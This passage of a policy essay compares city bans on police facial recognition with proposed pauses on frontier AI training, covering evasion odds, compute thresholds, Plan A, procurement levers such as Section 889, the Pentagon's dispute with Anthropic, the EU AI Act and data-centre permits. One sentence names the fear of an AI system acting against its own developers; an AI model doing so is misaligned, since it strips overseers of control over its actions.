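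Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* puts the count at 15 by June 2026 and describes a North Carolina man who lost his job, his home and custody of his children during three months in jail. The list of 14 omits Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. It includes only one case from New York City, where the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven in five years, according to The Chief.

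Wrongful arrests still seem to be rare compared with searches. If New York's police ran 26,000 searches in each of those five years, Legal Aid's seven cases would be about one per 19,000 searches. At that rate, a city of Austin's size that ran as many searches per resident as New York would wrongly arrest one person about every six years. The real rate is probably higher, because Legal Aid does not represent everyone and many defendants never learn that police used the software.

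So fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but the searches that escape a ban may be more likely than average to lead to one. A detective who has someone outside the department run a search often knows little about how it was done. At least three of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list followed a search by someone outside the department that obtained the warrant, although none of the three involved a city ban. If these outside searches were four times as likely as ordinary ones to end in a wrongful arrest, a ban that stopped 95 per cent of searches would prevent only 80 per cent of wrongful arrests.

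Another kind of harm may hardly shrink if police still break a ban occasionally. Lee Hepner, an aide to the supervisor who championed San Francisco's ban, told the ABA Journal that facial recognition had a dangerous chilling effect on society. Knowing that police rarely use it will not much reassure people who stay away from protests for fear of being identified.

A city can at least learn from an evasion. After the Lipps case, Fargo's police issued a temporary directive that forbids officers to use another individual department's facial recognition system and requires a commander to track every request (Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026)). Courts can also award money. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over an arrest he says rested only on a facial recognition match. The judge wrote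 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). No lawsuit will give Williams back her six months, but what happened to her may make the next person safer. The people who most fear frontier training think the first disaster might leave no second chance.

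### How many evaders, and how far behind

The assumption of twenty independent developers is artificial. As long as a dangerous model takes 110,000 H100s, perhaps only a few governments and large companies could try to train one in secret. With three developers instead of twenty, the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 36 to 86 per cent. Developers also learn from one another, so a published method that made training much cheaper could help all twenty at once. If the twenty always succeeded or failed together, the chance that nobody succeeded would be 95 per cent, but there would be a 5 per cent chance of twenty forbidden models.

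Not every forbidden model would cause a catastrophe. If one in five would, a developer with a 5 per cent chance of finishing a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With twenty such developers, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 82 per cent.

An evader would also be short of chips. Suppose companies with a million H100s each stop training, and a hidden project has 10,000. To train the same model as quickly as one of those companies could have when the pause began, the project needs methods a hundred times as efficient. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it would take almost four and a half years to reach that efficiency. The pause would still delay the model by years, though not prevent it. The project could shorten the delay by accepting a slower training run, but the delay would grow if the pause also slowed research.

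How much the evader's lag matters depends on what lawful developers do in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development under mutual checks and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lawful projects continue under the deal, so a hidden project would have to catch up with them. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A hidden project using that compute would have a small fraction of what the lawful projects have and would probably stay behind.

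The same 1.5 million chips would be a much bigger problem under a complete halt. They are nearly 14 times as many as a developer needs to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, and no lawful project would be ahead of the hidden one. Enforcers of a halt therefore have to keep hidden capacity below a fixed amount, whereas a slowdown can still work despite a larger hidden project if that project stays well behind the lawful ones.

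*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's developers, puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force its members to respond, at around 20 per cent. It puts the risk of the deal breaking down or seriously weakening higher, at about 50 per cent over the first ten years. Both figures are judgements, but they suggest that governments giving up on a pause is at least as serious a concern as covert projects evading it.

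### Gaining time

A pause meant to prevent superintelligence permanently has to outlast every improvement in algorithms and every change of government. A pause meant to gain a few years for safety research is easier to sustain. Koopmanschap and Barten, summarizing their study *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), say that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that deliberate concealment may raise this threshold. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, a run that takes 110,000 H100s today would take about 10,000 in a little over two years.

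The time gained is useful only if people use it well. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that a five-year slowdown in which researchers study advanced models, with AI help, could reduce the danger more than a ten-year halt at a low level of capability. The essay also explains how a bad pause could be worse than no pause. Governments could use up the political support for a second attempt, careful developers could lose their lead, and chips could pile up and make the race faster when the pause ended.

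The essay's author still prefers a crude slowdown to none, and estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future under a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50 per cent under a uniform ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. For readers who doubt that governments could run Plan A well, the gap between the last two numbers matters most. It is large but rests on one person's judgement.

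### What each limit costs

| | Use ban | Training pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must agree** | One council or legislature | One national government for a domestic pause; the United States, China and others for an international one |
| **What officials monitor** | Police purchases, search logs and email | Chip factories and data centres, and in the strictest plans researchers |
| **Lawful activity lost** | Police searches that would have found the right person | Useful new models above the limit, and under low limits some university research |
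| **How it ends** | A majority vote | A government withdraws or stops enforcing it |

Supporters of Plan A think the monitoring would be cheap. In notes to a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Forgoing the models that would otherwise have been trained would be a greater loss than the spending on monitoring.

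City bans are easy to pass but also easy to repeal. Five American municipalities passed facial recognition bans in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) attributed the change to rising crime and lobbying by developers. In New Orleans, homicide reports over two years were 67 per cent higher than in the two years before, and the city dropped its ban after 19 months.

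A council that repeals a facial recognition ban can pass it again, having lost only the protection in between. If a pause on frontier training collapses, developers can train models that no later agreement can reliably recall. To guard against this, Plan A would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China build its own in Canada. Neither country could easily defend its chips there, so each would have reason to destroy them if the deal failed. Neither government seems likely to accept this, but stockpiled chips are a real danger that few other pause proposals address.

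### Whether city bans change anything

The Markup found that police in several cities have said they can still get face matches from outside sources. Critics conclude that bans are largely symbolic. Some cities also banned a tool that their police may never have used. In *Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, Taliaferro (2025) looked for police use before the bans in the eight Massachusetts municipalities that have them. Emails obtained by the ACLU showed that police in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had requested searches of the state's licence photographs, but showed no requests from Easthampton, Northampton, Springfield or Worcester.

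The objection that bans are only symbolic is fair for places like Easthampton, although a ban there may have kept police from starting to use the technology. It is weaker for Boston, where records showed that the city had used the technology despite claiming it never had.

A more practical objection is that strict rules can achieve the same thing as bans. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argued in *Banning Facial Recognition Will Not Advance Efforts at Police Reform* (2020) that better standards, accountability and transparency would make bans unnecessary. Detroit is good evidence for this view. Its police made 115 facial recognition search requests in 2020, 28 in 2024 and only nine in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023. BridgeDetroit reports that the department credits rules it adopted in August 2024, which forbid arrests and photo lineups based only on a match.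 The department's reports include searches that the state police run for it, so it has not simply moved its searches elsewhere.

But Detroit adopted those rules to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020. The city's 2019 policy already said that a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest, yet in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that officers routinely ignore such rules and that only a ban will work. Detroit's experience suggests that rules can work when a court settlement backs them, but few cities have one.

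### Whether bans cost solved crimes

The best evidence against use bans comes from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (Kim and Joo, 2025), which found that clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police count as solved, fell significantly after full bans. The fall was similar for all racial and gender groups, which Kim and Joo take as a challenge to the assumption that the technology is biased. But most bans took effect in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder were changing police work across the country, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the bans.

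Taliaferro tested whether bans led to more crime by comparing the change in crime in the eight Massachusetts municipalities with bans to the change in places without them, using data from 293 cities and towns. Most kinds of crime showed no significant change. Vandalism rose by about four incidents a month per 100,000 people, but that result was only weakly significant, and because he tested a dozen categories, about one such result would be expected by chance. For all property crime, he estimated a rise of two incidents a month, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 12 to a rise of 16, which is too wide to rule out a moderate effect either way.

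Both studies could be right. Police might solve fewer crimes without a visible rise in crime, especially if few criminals know or care what software the police have.

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, summarised by the German crime prevention body Deutscher Präventionstag (2025), covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It links facial recognition to lower rates of homicide and felony violence, without greater racial disparity in arrests for violent crime. But Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) looked at 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of the technology contributed to greater racial disparity in arrests generally. Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson, who co-wrote that study, still argue in an essay quoted by beSpacific that facial recognition saves lives when police use it responsibly. Cities that adopt the technology early may also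 differ in budgets and other new equipment, and it is difficult for any such study to control for these differences completely.

Supporters of bans reply that police have seldom shown results. Before New Orleans restored police use of the technology, councilmember Lesli Harris told a police official, "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works", Coda Story reported. In the nine months from October 2022, the city's police reported 13 searches, which produced five possible identities, two of them bad matches, and no arrests, according to Biometric Update. These figures understate the technology's results, because New Orleans police later left arrests from a private camera network out of their reports. The studies make it plausible that a ban prevents police from solving some crimes, but they do not show how many.

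### Whether a pause can work without too much power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against restricting who can build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that such restrictions, which they call nonproliferation, create single points of failure and concentrate power. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that made nuclear controls workable. They argue that the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months.

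They argue that to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control which models companies could release and perhaps where researchers could work. It would then want similar powers over the next technology. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on them instead of preparing. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA or help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

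Supporters of a pause answer that AI does have a physical bottleneck, because training needs chips that only a few factories can make. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A use ban that stopped 98.5 per cent of searches would be excellent. For a training pause, however, the missing 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, nearly three times the number of H100s needed to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. An evader would still have to gather more than a third of those missing chips in one project, which is much harder than keeping them out of the records.

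Narayanan and Kapoor's point about rivals catching up within months is strongest against a pause by one country. If the United States and China both stopped, their developers would no longer release better models for others to copy. Resilience mainly defends against people who misuse AI, and it may help less against a system that acts against its own developers, which is what supporters of a pause fear most. But better protection for hospitals and power grids would be useful whether or not a pause held, and a government could start on it without anyone else's consent.

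The danger of concentrated power is harder to address, because the obvious remedy, openness, makes evasion easier. *Five counterintuitive insights* proposes that companies publish all their training code and algorithms, so that each country could regulate its own companies while outsiders watched, and no single regulator would hold all the knowledge. It estimates that this would give the wider world about 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions, but that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress in AI. Keeping the algorithms secret would cut the covert projects' share to about 7 per cent, but leave the public with almost no information.

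## Can government buying power slow frontier training?

Even without a treaty or licensing law, a government can attach conditions to the software it buys, the grants it gives and the building plans it approves. City purchase bans use this power only on the city's own departments. A national government could go further and refuse to buy from any company that trained models above a set limit, which would put pressure on the company without a general law against the training. The amount of pressure depends on how much the company would lose, and direct government contracts are a tiny part of a leading developer's income.

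### A purchase rule that reaches private firms

Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 shows how a purchasing rule can change what companies do on their own premises. It covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. NDIA, a defence industry association, lists the five in *What is Section 889?* as Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua.

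*Section 889 Policies*, on the government's procurement website, describes the section's two main parts. Part A took effect in August 2019 and stops agencies from buying anything that relies on the listed equipment as a substantial or essential component. Part B took effect a year later and stops agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment itself. Suppose a firm that cleans federal offices has Hikvision cameras in its own warehouse. Part A does not affect the firm, because it sells cleaning, but Part B requires it to replace the cameras or give up federal work, even though the two are unrelated.

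According to government training slides posted by Virginia Tech, Part A applies even to micro-purchases, the small purchases that staff can make without competitive bids. It exempts equipment that can neither redirect nor view users' data.

Enforcement is much weaker than the wording. Under the Federal Register (2019) notice that put Part A into contracts, purchasing officers had to ask each bidder for a declaration. For Part B, the Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, explains that a company makes its declaration after a "reasonable inquiry" into its own equipment. That inquiry does not have to include an audit. A company that later discovers listed equipment has to tell the government, according to the official flyer *Section 889 Implementation*. A knowingly false declaration can bring triple damages under the False Claims Act, but only if someone discovers it.

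In July 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing catalogue, reported that contractors were offering prohibited items through it. The inspector general criticised the agency for relying on contractors' own declarations and for doing too little about sellers that repeatedly broke the rule. The audit looked at what contractors sold to the government. Cameras in a contractor's own warehouse are harder to check because no federal buyer sees them.

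Congress could write a similar rule for AI. The equivalent of Part A would stop agencies from buying models from a developer that trained above a compute threshold. The equivalent of Part B would stop them from contracting with any company that used that developer's models, which would put far more of the developer's sales at risk. But a cleaning firm can replace a Hikvision camera with another brand fairly cheaply. If every leading developer exceeded the threshold, contractors would have to give up the best AI models, and they would lobby hard against the rule.

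### DeepSeek on government devices

Bans on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek have a narrower purpose. Officials worried that anything their staff typed into the company's app would go to servers in China. Texas barred the app from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Australia and Taiwan also kept it off government systems.

A device ban deals with that worry reasonably well, since an IT department can block an app on the phones it manages. But the ban cannot stop an employee from pasting the same document into DeepSeek on a personal phone. Depending on its wording, it may also let an agency run a DeepSeek model on American servers, because the company publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

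The bans on government use of DeepSeek did not restrict training, and they gave the company little reason to change it. The app was free, so DeepSeek lost almost no sales, and it went on to release new models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US defence department tried to change a developer's behaviour in 2026, and it had a contract it could withhold. In July 2025 it had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

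On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

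The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". His ban was broader than Part B of Section 889, which covers only contractors' use of certain equipment. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a caterer on a military base from using Claude to plan menus.

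Agencies began blocking Claude the same day. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. A preliminary injunction on 26 March stopped the government from carrying out these orders.

#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The judge wrote that the law behind the designation was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the boycott by contractors. The judge accepted throughout that the department could choose another supplier.

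The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged that designation separately in Washington. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned contractors that they still had duties under the second designation after the California injunction. In April the Washington court declined to suspend that designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

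On 25 September the same court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defence work. The restriction also covers contractors when they work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

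Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. The company argues that the ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, an appeals panel has approved an exclusion from defence work, and a lower court has rejected the wider boycott.

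#### Which way the pressure ran

The department used its buying power to get fewer limits on AI. In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract the department signs. Another administration could order a clause that restricted training, but the next one could delete it, so contract terms are a poor basis for a pause that has to last for years.

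The pressure also failed to move Anthropic, at least on the two uses it cared about most. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the department without AI. Hegseth could tell the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks collapsed. The department would be in a weaker position if it demanded that every leading developer stop training, because if they all refused, it would have no comparable vendor.

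The government might not want to ask a developer to stop training anyway, because officials seem keen to have the next model. In April, within weeks of the order to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying the company's new model, Mythos.

An agency may choose what to buy, but a president needs authority from Congress to use contracts to control what a company does outside them. Partly for this reason, courts blocked President Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. Section 889 is easier to defend in court because Congress wrote the restriction on contractors into the statute. A similar condition on training would probably need its own statute, and a Congress willing to pass one might be willing to pass a licensing law instead.

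### What a developer would lose by refusing

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure works out to about $90 million a day. The defence agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic could earn that much from its other customers in a little over two days.

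If the government had made that agreement conditional on a halt to frontier training, Anthropic could have refused and lost up to $50 million every six months, or 0.3 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The real share was probably smaller, since the agreement's $200 million value was a ceiling.

The possible loss grows if the condition also covers other agencies and contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It gave no exact figure, so the table uses $2 billion and $5 billion as examples. The table also includes a hypothetical $1 billion a year in direct federal contracts, ten times the maximum value of the defence agreement.

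| Business at risk | Loss per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The defence agreement at its maximum | $100 million | 0.3% |
| Federal contracts ten times as large | $1 billion | 3% |
| Federal agencies and defence contractors, low guess | $2 billion | 6% |
| Federal agencies and defence contractors, high guess | $5 billion | 15% |

The shares are based on an assumed annual revenue of $32.6 billion, twice the first-half figure. Sales were growing quickly, so 2026 revenue is likely to be higher and the shares lower. Anthropic also had a reason to make the harm look large, because it was asking a judge to stop the restrictions.

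Even 15 per cent may be too little. A developer that stopped training alone would soon be selling an older model than its rivals, and its customers can switch quickly. If the halt cost it a fifth of its sales, refusing the condition would be cheaper in every row of the table. The developer would also still have to pay for what it had already committed to buy. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business with "a $441 billion asterisk", a reference to its commitments. The whole defence agreement is worth less than a two-thousandth of that.

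The government may have more influence over a company that needs investors than revenue alone suggests. Anthropic's IPO filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), although Franzen cautions that this figure needs explaining. The filing also lists the conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors (AFP, 2026, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*). Investors had already asked the company about the designation. A public threat from the president could therefore cost a developer more than the contract, especially shortly before a share sale. Still, Anthropic was able to file for an IPO during the dispute.

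A condition would work better if it applied to all the leading developers at once, since none would then lose customers to American rivals that kept training. The government could write a clause that took effect only after every major supplier had accepted it. These contracts would create a domestic pause and help companies that already wanted to slow down trust each other. But a company could leave by giving up its government sales, and if those were as small as Anthropic's defence agreement, the risk of losing them would not keep it in the pause for long.

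### Grants, markets and building permits

Governments also have tools that do not depend on what they buy. Some are stronger than a contract, but they are used at different stages, and only those used before or during training can stop a dangerous model from being built.

| Lever | What the government withholds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in a federal contract | Sales to agencies | Before training, if the contract says so |
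| Rule modelled on Part B of Section 889 | Sales to agencies and their contractors | Before training, if the law sets a threshold |
| Grant condition for police | Federal money for local policing | After training; it limits the use of finished software |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Access to the European market | Mostly after training, though the developer may have to give notice earlier |
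| Halt on data centre permits | Permission to build | Before training, whatever the chips are for |

#### Grants to police

Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act since 2020, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would restrict federal agencies directly. It would also make states and cities ineligible for Byrne grants, which are federal grants for local law enforcement, unless they adopted similar restrictions. A city could still use facial recognition, but it would lose access to the grants.

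These grants come to a few hundred million dollars a year, while state and local governments spend well over $100 billion on police. Relative to police budgets, the grants are about as small as the defence agreement was for Anthropic. Financial pressure could still work better on police than on a frontier developer, because a department can give up facial recognition and carry on with almost all its other work, while a developer that gives up training loses the basis of its next product.

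American states have changed their laws to keep fairly small sums of federal money. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold 5 per cent of federal highway money, rising to 10 per cent, from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. By 1988 every state had a minimum age of 21. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In a 2012 case on health insurance, it ruled that Congress may not threaten to withhold so much money that states have no real choice.

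Grant conditions would have much less effect on frontier developers, which get their money mainly from sales and investment. A condition on training would restrict universities most, because they depend heavily on federal research grants, but few of them have enough chips to exceed any but the lowest proposed thresholds.

#### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over a developer than any of these purchasing rules gives a government. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require their providers to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

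For a company with $32.6 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be nearly $1 billion, about ten times the maximum yearly value of the defence agreement. However, the Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, and Anthropic's half-year revenue grew about fourteenfold in one year. The fine could therefore be a small part of what the company was earning by the time it had to pay. Losing the European market would hurt such a company for much longer than a single fine.

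A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission may learn about a large training run before it ends. But the notice is not a request for permission, and the Act gives the Commission no general power to refuse a run because of its size.

The Act also does not cover research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Like the American proposals to block releases, it therefore lets a company train a model and use it only internally, if the company gives up European sales of that model. A market restriction works best against a company that trains models to sell them soon.

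European legislators could influence training decisions by announcing in advance that they would exclude every future model trained above a fixed threshold. A developer would then have to weigh the lost sales before starting a run. Under the present rules, a company can reasonably expect to sell a very large model in Europe if it meets its safety duties, so the law gives it a reason to manage risks but not to forgo training.

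#### Permits for data centres

A town may be able to refuse permission for a building that OpenAI needs, even though it has no authority over the company's research. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, passed a one-year halt on new data centres after residents objected to a proposed site. State legislators have proposed wider halts, including a New York bill of February 2026 that would stop new permits for at least three years.

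Halting data centre permits takes effect well before training and is easy to enforce, because nobody can hide the construction of a large data centre from its neighbours. But a halt applies to all data centres alike. A site for storing hospital records may need the same permit as one for training AI, and a site that its owner describes as serving chatbot users can later train models on the same chips. To restrict only training, officials would need to set conditions on how the owner uses the site and have some way to inspect it.

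A halt would also not affect clusters already running, some of which are large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would limit how quickly later runs could grow, but only after a year or two, because developers would first finish the sites that already had permits.

People who ask for these halts often worry about electricity prices, water and noise. A developer can address those concerns by paying for a power station or choosing a quieter cooling system, and the council may then approve the site under an agreement that doesn't mention training.

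Developers can also go elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow a limited number again in 2022. Meanwhile, much of the demand moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia, where land and power were easier to get. A company refused a permit in Missouri can move even more easily, to another American state with the same federal law and the same suppliers. Local halts would hold back the largest training runs only if they spread to most of the places with enough spare power, and towns that want the tax revenue have a good reason not to join.
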